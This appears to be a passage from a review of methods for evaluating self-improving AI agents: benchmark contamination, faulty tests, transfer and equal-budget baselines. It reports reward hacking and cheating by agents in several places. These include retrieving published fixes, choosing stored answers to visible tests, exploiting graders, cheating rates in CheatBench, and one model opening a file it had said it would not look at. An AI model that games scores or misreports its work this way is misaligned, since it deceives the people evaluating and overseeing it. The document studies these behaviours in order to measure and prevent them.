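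These experiments are several years old, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves may not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In all three studies the "true" reward also came from a model, so the curves are weaker evidence of what people would have preferred.

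Whether the true score falls as the development score rises depends on how the development score's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that, like the development score, equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing a higher score only becomes less useful. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true performance, the highest scores can correspond to lower true performance.

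A loophole in a benchmark can produce errors of this second kind. Suppose that the scores of 999 candidates are each off by a few points, while the thousandth candidate has found a way to get full marks without doing the tasks. A loop that promotes the highest scorer will choose the thousandth, even if it is bad at the tasks.

### Answers that the agent remembers or finds

The most familiar fault in a benchmark is contamination, which means that a model has seen the test's problems or answers during training. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its problems come from public code projects where programmers have already fixed the bugs. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why OpenAI would no longer report scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic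 and Google about each problem, over as many as 15 turns. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

Contamination inflates an agent's score, but it less clearly inflates the gain from self-improvement. If the loop changes only the harness, the starting and final agents use the same model, with the same memorized material. The measured gain is misleading to the extent that the changes help the agent recall answers or look them up. For example, a web search tool may help with real work but also lead the agent to published solutions.

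Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), of the AI company Poolside, describe in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how a model learned to look up answers during training. Poolside was training its model Laguna M.1 with reinforcement learning, and over one weekend the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by about 20 points to 64%. That score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. They found that the test environments still contained each project's later history, including the fix, and that the agent was looking up the fix there.

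Removing the history did not end the problem. When Adams and colleagues read more of the agent's records, they found it searching for the same fixes in public copies of the projects and elsewhere on the web. Other companies' agents did similar things. Some cases were hard to classify. On one graphics task, the agent took ideas from a related program on its author's website without copying it, which is also how human programmers work.

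### One run, three scores

When an agent looks up an answer, somebody has to decide how to score the attempt, and the choice can matter more than the agent's ability. Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined successful SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of them, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent's overall score was 87.1%. If the 63% applies to that run, three reasonable rules give very different results:

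| Treatment of retrieved fixes | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as solved | 87.1% |
| Leave those tasks out | 71.4% |
| Count them as failed | 32.2% |

With the project history sealed and internet access restricted, the agent scored 73.0%. To reach that score, it must have solved at least half of the tasks for which it had earlier retrieved the fix, even if it solved every other task. The lowest of the three scores, which counts all of those tasks as failed, therefore understates the agent's ability. But a company that wants to know whether it can trust the agent to follow the rules might still count them as failed.

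The leak also distorted the comparison between models. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% under the same restrictions, and Opus's lead over it grew from 12 points to 19. Cursor took these measurements itself, though they reflect poorly on its own product.

The scoring rule in a self-improvement loop determines which edits the loop keeps. If a task counts as solved when the agent looks up the answer, the loop will keep an edit that makes the agent better at looking up answers. It will tend to reject the same edit if those tasks count as failed.

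### Tests that reject correct work

Contamination makes scores too high, but strict tests can make them too low. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation that the problem description did not specify. One set of tests looked for a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name would fail.
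- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If an agent could not pass any of them legitimately, its highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

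Strict tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

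The best score on the same 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An agent that scores 80.3% solves 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named overly weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). The agent must therefore have passed at least 36 others despite misleading instructions or tests that checked for something the instructions left out. It may have guessed, followed the conventions of the surrounding code, remembered the fix or found it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

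A faulty test can also mislead an improver that learns from failures. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) tried the memory method ACE on Toolathlon, a varied and difficult benchmark of tool use, and found no consistent improvement. Hu then ran an automated audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed. The audit reported faults in the benchmark for all 74 tasks, and faults in the agent as well for 35 of them.

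Because Hu picked tasks with many failures, the audit cannot show how common faults are in Toolathlon as a whole. It does suggest that in about half of these cases, the agent had no demonstrated mistake of its own to learn from. An improver that blames the agent for every failure may write a rule that suits only a faulty test.

### Graders that accept wrong work

A grader can also pass work that it should reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches for 95 of its problems, written by five AI models and the original human programmers. METR reports that the maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the tests. Some of those patches may still have been correct, because a maintainer may turn down a working patch for its style.

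Some graders are open to much cruder exploits. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports on an audit in which Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Without solving a single task, the agent scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The researchers say this happened because the benchmarks did not keep the agent sufficiently separate from the system that graded it.

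The Berkeley team set out to exploit the graders, so their results show that such exploits are possible but not how often ordinary agents use them. But a self-improvement loop tries many candidates, so it is more likely than a single test to find a flaw in a grader and then build on it.

One case shows how the promotion rule can prefer the exploit to honest work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features. Held-out tests then combined the same features, without adding new requirements. In one run, an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute:

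| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| A real compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Stored answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |

The search found the real compiler first, but selected the stored answers because they scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between the two scores reward hacking, but a merely incompetent programmer would also produce a gap, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation.

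Adding visible tests narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

### How often optimisation misses its goal

An earlier study by the same group, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured how often a loop raises its own score without achieving its purpose. An agent repeatedly edited a program, ran a public evaluation and used the score to choose which versions to develop further. A private evaluation, which the agent never saw, measured whether the changes had been useful. The study covered two kinds of task:

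- In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent tried to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that does one step of a neural network's calculations. The public score was the speed of the kernel by itself. The private score was the training speed of a whole model that used it.
- In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, the agent improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. The public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set.

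Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, worked on each task for 100 steps, with three trials of every setting. Besides the plain loop, Zhao and colleagues tested four versions in which the model sometimes reviewed its own history for signs of reward hacking. These are the shares of optimisations that they classified as reward hacking:

| Version of the loop | GPU kernels | Algorithms |
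|---|---|---|
| No self-review | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance of review after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| Review after each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |
| Overall | 73.8% | 46.8% |

The overall figures are the share of all optimisations that improved the public score but not the private one. The kernel figures include cases in which the private evaluation failed to run. An optimisation counts whether or not the agent meant to game the score, so the figures do not mean that agents cheated three quarters of the time.

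Many of the kernel cases may be real improvements that were too small to matter. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 1% of training time shortens the run by only about 0.5%, which random variation in the timing could easily hide. The algorithm cases may include ordinary overfitting to a small number of test cases. The study is good evidence that the public score was a poor guide to usefulness, but much weaker evidence of exploitation.

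The problem grew as the kernel runs continued. The share of tasks with a gain on the public score exceeded the share with a gain on the private score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues think that the early steps capture most of the real gains, and that later steps increasingly select changes that help only the public score.

It is unclear whether self-review helps. A 15% chance of review reduced the problem, but 10% and 20% chances did not. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so the result needs repeating. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate of the problem for kernels but the highest for algorithms.

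*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a counterexample, a loop that rewrote an agent's harness and chose versions by a numerical grade. On 38 kernel cases not used in the selection, later versions in the line of descent hacked the reward less often, even though the grade had not measured this behaviour. Selection for a score can therefore also favour habits that make an agent more honest, although the study does not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

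### Differences between current models

How often an agent takes a shortcut depends heavily on the model. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one, an agent had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the agent's skill, and a leftover file revealed where a colleague had saved a finished design. An agent that found this clue was counted as cheating only if it then opened the colleague's file.

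The overall score is an average over ten categories. In nine of them it is the percentage of attempts or tasks with cheating, and in the tenth it measures how far the agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion. These are the overall scores and two of the categories:

| Agent's model | Overall | Mathematical research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% |
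| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% |

How often an agent cheats on one kind of task is a poor guide to how often it cheats on another. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but it opened the planted proof in 95% of the mathematical ones. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on matched tasks, partly because they found fewer of the clues.

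The percentages probably overstate how often these agents cheat in ordinary work, because some of the tasks could not be passed honestly. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejected the true number of pieces and accepted only a planted number. The checker for the writing tasks gave the higher mark only to text that closely matched another candidate's. The benchmark therefore mostly measures what agents do when honest attempts keep failing. A self-improvement loop often puts its agent in a similar position, since the tasks that remain unsolved are the hard or faulty ones.

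The cheating rate also varied with the harness. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in its maker's harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one, excluding the category that uses no harness. A loop that edits only the harness could therefore change how often its agent cheats.

### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Telling Gemini to do its own work raised its score slightly. Adams and colleagues also found that an explicit rule reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. They also value the rule because it makes it fair to penalise an agent that breaks it. In a self-improvement loop, the rule should be kept where the improver cannot edit it, or a later rewrite may remove it.

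Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, also thinks such instructions are useful, but he warned in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that more capable systems may find unexpected ways around them.

Cutting off the network stops an agent from downloading an answer, but the agent can still find the answer if the test environment contains it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety hides the project history and blocks the main site that hosts the fixes, but cautions that agents may still find them another way. Blocking the network completely is often impractical because some tasks need it to install software or fetch data. It would also mean not testing how well the agent searches for information, which is part of what many people use agents for.

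Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has trained on the answers. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, although this is expensive. Private tasks can still have tests that reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones, and the grader may not be isolated from the agent. Finding these faults requires separate checks, such as having several people solve the tasks and confirming that an agent that does nothing useful scores zero.

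Planted shortcuts often let a program detect cheating. However, as Phan and colleagues point out, a low cheating rate shows only that the agent did not take those particular shortcuts. If a self-improvement loop used that rate to choose among candidates, it might produce agents that avoid the planted shortcuts and take others, so it is safer to keep the planted shortcuts for the audit. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated at a higher rate than the rest (74.6% versus 62.3%), perhaps because the agents that examined a shortcut most closely were the most likely both to comment on it and to use it.

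Reviewing transcripts can reveal exploits that nobody planned for. Adams and colleagues found that model judges with good instructions were effective at spotting known kinds of reward hacking, but they miss kinds their instructions do not cover. The team therefore also logs the agent's network requests and has people read samples. Reviewers need a record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote. In one of the protein tasks, Claude Opus 5 said it should not look at the colleague's work, but then opened the file in its next step.

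Researchers need to renew even a good set of tasks, because published tasks and their answers can end up in the training data of later models. Whenever the tests change, researchers also have to run an older version of the agent on the new tasks. They need to audit the new tasks before a self-improvement loop relies on them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after the benchmark had been used to compare models for months.

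## Whether a gain survives new tasks and an equal budget

A sound benchmark and careful statistics can show that an agent has improved at a certain set of tasks. But the improvement may not extend to other tasks, and a simpler use of the same computing budget, such as letting the original agent try each task several times, might have achieved as much.

### Three tests of transfer

A gain transfers if it holds under conditions that the loop did not use to choose its changes. Researchers vary three conditions:

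- New tasks of the same kind show whether the agent has merely fitted the tasks used in the search.
- New kinds of task show whether the changes help outside the field in which the loop found them.
- A different model shows whether a harness works only with the model for which the loop developed it.

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. A rule about citing court decisions may help with every new legal task but be useless in engineering. A prompt that corrects one model's habit of stopping early may do nothing for a model without that habit.

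The Darwin Gödel Machine kept about two thirds of its gain when tested on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of whose tasks the search had not used. Zhang and colleagues also report that the features it discovered transfer across models, benchmarks and tasks. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes and o3-mini used the resulting harness on the benchmark. Because o3-mini's scores guided the search, good results with o3-mini in that run are not evidence of transfer to a new model.

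### From one coding benchmark to another

The Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), usually base an edit on the record of a single failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the improver compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. A fault that recurs across tasks is more likely to come from the agent than from the peculiarities of one task, so edits based on such comparisons should be more general.

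Liu and colleagues ran HGM and their own Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) on 60 Polyglot tasks, using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They then froze the two final harnesses and tested them on subsets of SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Harness | Polyglot (search tasks) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
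| HGM | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| MGM | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

HGM gained 27 points on the search tasks, but the gain did not carry over to the other two benchmarks, where it lost 3.4 points on one and gained 1.6 on the other. MGM gained 42.4 points on the search tasks and 10.0 and 13.3 points on the other two benchmarks.

The percentages are consistent with subsets of 60 tasks, so MGM's gains amount to six and eight tasks. If two harnesses get different results on 20% of tasks, the standard error of a gain is 5.8 points on one subset and 4.1 points on both together. MGM's average gain of 11.7 points is almost three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that another run of the loop would produce a harness that transfers as well, because Liu and colleagues could run only a few independent searches.

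Overfitting may not explain all of the drop from 42 points to about 12. Some tasks on the harder benchmarks may be too hard for this model with any harness, and gains in percentage points are hard to compare between benchmarks with different starting scores. HGM's result is stronger evidence of overfitting, because HGM gained almost nothing on the same tasks with the same model.

### From legal work to other office work

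In *RRSI* (regularized recursive self-improvement), Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) improved a harness around Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. They then tested the result separately on 40 other legal tasks and on new kinds of task, using three benchmarks of other professional work (JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents). Regularization means restricting a learner so that it doesn't fit its data too closely.

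The restrictions apply to both proposing and promoting changes. A candidate may combine several edits early in the run but fewer later. A critic model rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. A candidate's score may not fall below the best so far by more than an allowance for noise, and the candidate may use more tokens only if its score rises enough to justify them. Parts of the harness that have stopped producing gains become targets for deletion.

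Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with the same loop without these restrictions, and with four existing methods that had the same budget of candidates:

| Harness | Development tasks | New legal tasks | Average of the three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Loop without restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
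| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Without restrictions, the loop gained 3.4 points on the development tasks, 2.0 on new legal tasks and 0.6 on other work. The starting harness scored only 39.7 on the other work, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the small gain there. If the gain on new legal tasks is reliable, much of the improvement was real but specialised, and a law firm might be satisfied with it. But there were only 40 of those tasks, and raising the score on one of them from zero to full marks would lift the average by more than 2 points, so the gain is weak evidence either way.

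RRSI had the smallest gain on the development tasks and by far the largest on other tasks. Choosing among these methods by development score would therefore have ranked it last. Xia and colleagues set RRSI's limits on cost using only the development tasks and kept them fixed for the other benchmarks, which makes the comparison more credible. The average on other tasks fell to 41.9 when they removed the restrictions on proposals and to 41.0 when they removed those on promotion. These differences are small enough that luck in the search may account for part of them.

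A model judge scores the legal tasks, JobBench and GDPval, so a harness could have gained by writing in a style that such judges score highly. Xia and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in engineering design, where simulators and other automatic tests grade the results. After a search on 61 design tasks, RRSI raised the score on a separate engineering benchmark by 4.3 points, or 24%. This makes it unlikely that writing style explains all of the transfer.

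The size of the gain is still uncertain. In coding, RRSI gained 6.0 points on the search tasks and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an unchanged agent's score on that benchmark typically varies by about 1.5 points from run to run, so a 1.8-point gain must be measured over several runs to count as strong evidence.

### External gains that shrink from round to round

Testing transfer only at the end of a run can hide when the loop stopped making general progress. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system that improves the training data for models that interpret electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the error rate on the tasks that supplied its feedback fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. On seven external benchmarks, the gain was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third.

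The first round therefore produced almost four fifths of the total external gain. In the third, scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks, so the average of 0.38 includes losses as well as gains. Someone who saw only the total of 16.46 points might run a fourth round, but the results for each round suggest that it would add little.

External gains may shrink because the loop is overfitting or because the easy improvements have run out. If the easy improvements have run out, progress on the feedback tasks should slow too. If the feedback score keeps rising at the same rate while the external gains shrink, the loop is probably overfitting to its feedback tasks. Telling the two apart requires both scores for every round, and only 10 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined report them.

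How much a failure to transfer matters depends on what the researchers claim. Researchers who claim only that an agent got better at legal work do not need to show that it also got better at engineering. But in 27 of the 90 studies, the title, abstract or introduction describes a broader scope than the experiments cover. Human coders found this mismatch in 55% of a random sample, so the count of 27 probably misses many cases.

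### A new model on old tasks

Liu and colleagues also took harnesses that HGM and MGM had developed with Qwen on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and ran them with two other models:

| Model | Starting harness | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the search) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

Both harnesses helped the DeepSeek models more than they helped the model used in the search. This may be because the starting harness suited the DeepSeek models badly, so any sensible revision had more to fix. Their low starting scores fit this explanation but don't prove it.

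These are the same 60 tasks that the loops used during the search. If a harness contains a rule that happens to suit those tasks, the rule may also help another model on them. The experiment therefore shows that the changes do not depend on Qwen, but it does not rule out that they depend on the tasks. In HGM, for example, the SWE-bench harness worked with new models, while the Polyglot harness failed on new benchmarks.

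A test by Xia and colleagues has the same limit. They ran a harness developed with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the score on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.2% to 14.6%. They describe this as a relative gain of 30%, but it amounts to three more of the benchmark's 89 tasks solved. The search had also used all 89 tasks, so none of them were new.

The strictest test changes the model and the tasks together. Liu and colleagues came closer to this by running MGM's Polyglot harness with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 225 Polyglot tasks, where the combination scored 96.9%. That score alone doesn't measure how much the harness contributed, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also do well on Polyglot with the starting harness.

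### When theory guarantees generalisation

Learning theory gives a general condition under which results on a sample extend to new examples. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies this condition to learners that modify themselves. Unlike an ordinary learner, which chooses one rule from a fixed set, a self-modifying learner can also change the set.

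Capacity measures how flexible such a set of rules is. One common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the set contains a rule to fit every pattern of yes-or-no labels. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the learner classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so this set can fit any labels on d + 1 points, but not on d + 2.

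Suppose the learner has ten training examples, each labeled by a coin toss. If it raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves the fit, it will fit all ten examples by degree 9. It will still mislabel about half of all new examples, even though each increase in degree looked like an improvement on the training examples.

Wang and colleagues consider every rule in every set that a learner could reach by its method of self-modification. If the capacity of this whole family, measured by VC dimension, has a fixed limit, then enough data will, with high probability, bring the learner close to the best rule in the family, whatever distribution the data come from. Without such a limit, no such guarantee is possible. Checking each version separately isn't enough, because the collection of all possible programs has unlimited capacity even though each fixed program, which gives only one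 answer to each example, has a VC dimension of zero.

They also propose a rule that promotes a change only if it improves the score on independent validation data by a set margin and keeps the capacity below a limit K that depends on the number of training examples m. The possible error from fitting the sample is then roughly proportional to √(K/m), so halving it takes four times as much data.

Language-model agents easily meet the condition, because any cap on the length of a harness also limits the capacity. But like the counting argument for short descriptions, the guarantee is useless when a harness may run to thousands of tokens and the test has only 200 tasks.

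The loop may avoid overfitting even without a useful guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of tasks, including ones designed to defeat the learner. A language model also proposes mostly sensible edits, so it may reach far fewer harnesses than it could write. The theory allows for this by counting only the harnesses that the learner's own policy can reach, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure that for a language model.

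The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, so even a tight limit on capacity would not guarantee that a harness developed on legal work helps with engineering. RRSI does not impose such a limit. It restricts how the search proceeds but leaves every part of the harness open to editing, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### What else the same budget could buy

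An agent may score higher after a self-improvement loop because it now does more work on each task, or because the researchers tried many versions. To credit the loop itself, one has to compare it with other ways of spending the same resources. Chen and colleagues name three:

- Repeated sampling, also called best-of-N, lets the starting agent attempt each task several times and selects one of the results.
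- A fixed improver makes as many proposals as the loop does, but never changes itself.
- A larger search spends the loop's budget on trying more variants of the initial system.

Of the 90 studies, 87% compare their system with a baseline, but only 37% give the baseline the same budget as the loop. Xia and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, among studies that found apparent improvements can come from fitting particular tasks or from extra computation during the test.

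In the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-improver baseline, the starting agent wrote all the changes. This baseline achieved almost two thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench. The full system's 11-point advantage may be real, but one such comparison is not enough to rule out luck in the search.

Repeated sampling is an especially relevant baseline for that system because the loop added a form of it to the evolved harness, in which a model chooses the best of several attempts. Giving the starting agent the same number of attempts and the same selection method would show how much of the gain comes from repeated sampling and selection.

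The comparison between MGM and HGM matches the search budget more closely than most. Each loop ran 200 task evaluations and made 24 edits, and the Polyglot runs took 40 and 44 hours on eight H100 processors. This is good evidence that MGM made better use of its search than HGM. It doesn't show that either loop beats repeated sampling. Testing that would require running the starting harness several times per task on the same budget.

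Researchers also have to say which quantity they matched. Two loops may make the same number of proposals while one uses far more tokens on each. Liu and colleagues report that their operations used similar numbers of tokens on average, within the same order of magnitude, but those averages could still differ substantially.

### A gain that disappears at equal cost

In the study by Xia and colleagues, the starting harness used 1.56 million tokens per attempt on the legal tasks. The harness produced by the unrestricted loop used 3.80 million, or 2.4 times as many. The following example uses these token counts with invented success rates.

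Suppose the starting harness always solves 40 of 100 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 40. With one attempt at each task, it solves 50 on average. The evolved harness solves 58, an apparent gain of 8 tasks.

If the starting harness retries each task until it passes a reliable test or has made four attempts, it needs on average 100 first attempts, 50 second attempts, 45 third attempts and 42.5 fourth attempts. The total is 237.5 attempts, or 2.375 per task. Four attempts solve 15/16 of the 20 uncertain tasks on average, so the expected number of solved tasks is 40 + 18.75 = 58.75.

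| Method | Tasks solved out of 100 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 50 | 1.56 million |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 58 | 3.80 million |
| Starting harness, up to four attempts | 58.75 | 3.71 million |

The loop solved more tasks by using more tokens, but the gain disappeared when simple repetition was given an equal budget and solved just as many.

This result depends on having a reliable test to identify a successful attempt. Without one, if the agent submits an attempt at random, four attempts still solve only 50 tasks, and the evolved harness keeps its 8-task advantage. Repeated sampling is therefore a strong baseline for programming with good visible tests but a weak one for legal writing. For a fair comparison, the baseline should use only the checks that the agent would have in actual use, not the benchmark's hidden answers.

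RRSI's harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, 55% more than the starting harness, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain from evolution comes from extra computation. They compared RRSI with the starting harness and with other loops. To measure how much of the gain would remain at an equal token budget, they would also need to test the starting harness with 55% more tokens per attempt.

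A loop can take cost into account while it runs. For a candidate whose gain exceeds the noise allowance, RRSI requires

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ × ΔS

where ΔC is the relative increase in token use, ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ set how much extra cost a gain may justify. If β₀ is 2% and β₁ is 5% per point, a 2-point gain may raise the cost by up to 12%. The rule compares each candidate with the current harness, so increases can compound. Ten of them at 12% each would triple the cost, unless later pruning brought it down again.

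### A cost paid once and a product used many times

Defenders of self-improvement loops can reply that it is unfair to count the full cost of the search against the test tasks. A company pays for the search once and may then use the harness on many thousands of tasks, while repeated sampling adds to the cost of every task.

The cost of a search matters less when it is spread over more tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search cost about $22,000, and an attempt at one task cost about $5.83, so the same money would have bought the starting agent roughly 3,800 more attempts. That is about 19 extra attempts per task if there are 200 tasks to solve. With 100,000 tasks, most would get no extra attempt, whereas the search would add only 22 cents to the cost of each task.

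The cost of a search can be recovered over many tasks, but only if the resulting harness costs less per task than another method with the same success rate. Suppose an evolved harness costs $6 per task and repeated sampling reaches the same success rate for $10. The harness saves $4 per task, so a $22,000 search pays for itself after 5,500 tasks. If the harness costs $12 per task, the search never pays for itself, and each task adds $2 to the loss.

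The harness also has to stay useful long enough to reach that point. Xia and colleagues note that the best harness depends on the model, so the engineering has to be repeated with each new release. MGM's results are somewhat encouraging, because its harness helped two models that weren't used in the search. Liu and colleagues suggest developing harnesses with small, cheap models and then using them with stronger ones. Their experiments support this more for familiar tasks than for new kinds of work, where HGM's harness didn't help.

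Chen and colleagues separate three questions about cost that people tend to mix. Comparing the final agent with alternatives at an equal cost per task shows whether it is a better product. Comparing the loop with other searches at an equal search budget shows whether self-improvement is a better way to find such an agent. Whether the loop was worth running depends on its total cost, including failed candidates, evaluation and human work. A company with 100,000 tasks may reasonably disregard the price of the search, but a researcher who claims that self-improvement finds better agents than an ordinary search must still give both the same budget.

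## Whether the agent has become better at improving

A loop can find better agents than an ordinary search on the same budget even if its improver never changes. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea, in which the changes the loop keeps also make it better at finding further changes. A benchmark score alone cannot establish this, because it measures how well an agent does its tasks, not how well it improves agents.

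### Five claims

Chen and colleagues separate five claims that researchers make about self-improvement loops. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The final agent is better than the first | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and equal evaluation budgets |
| Gains accumulate from round to round | An audited score for every retained version, on the same tasks |
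| Gains recur when the loop runs again | At least two complete runs from the same start, with audited results and the spread between them |
| The improver has become better | An earlier and a later improver at work on the same starting agent with the same budget, and an audit of what each produces |
| The improver's gains grow | Several comparisons of the fourth kind over a stated period, with the total cost |

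A study can have good evidence for one of these claims and none for the next. A loop may reliably end with a better agent even though performance drops in some rounds. An improver may also get better while the agent barely improves, because the remaining problems are harder. The first three claims can be true of a loop whose improver never changes, and many useful systems work this way.

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose that four successive improvers each work on the same starting agent and produce gains of 5, 7, 8 and 8.5 points. The later improvers' lead over the first grows from 2 to 3 to 3.5 points, but their lead over their predecessors shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5. One researcher could describe this as growth and another as a slowdown, so Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which quantity is supposed to grow.

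### Why one run cannot show a better improver

In an ordinary run, the agent and the improver change together. The first improver works on the first agent in round 1, and by round 50 a later improver is working on a later agent. The run therefore doesn't show what the first improver would have done with the later agent.

Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on agent s with a fixed budget. A later improver I′ is better than an earlier one I, for that agent, if

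g(s, I′) > g(s, I)

The run supplies at most one side of this comparison for any given agent.

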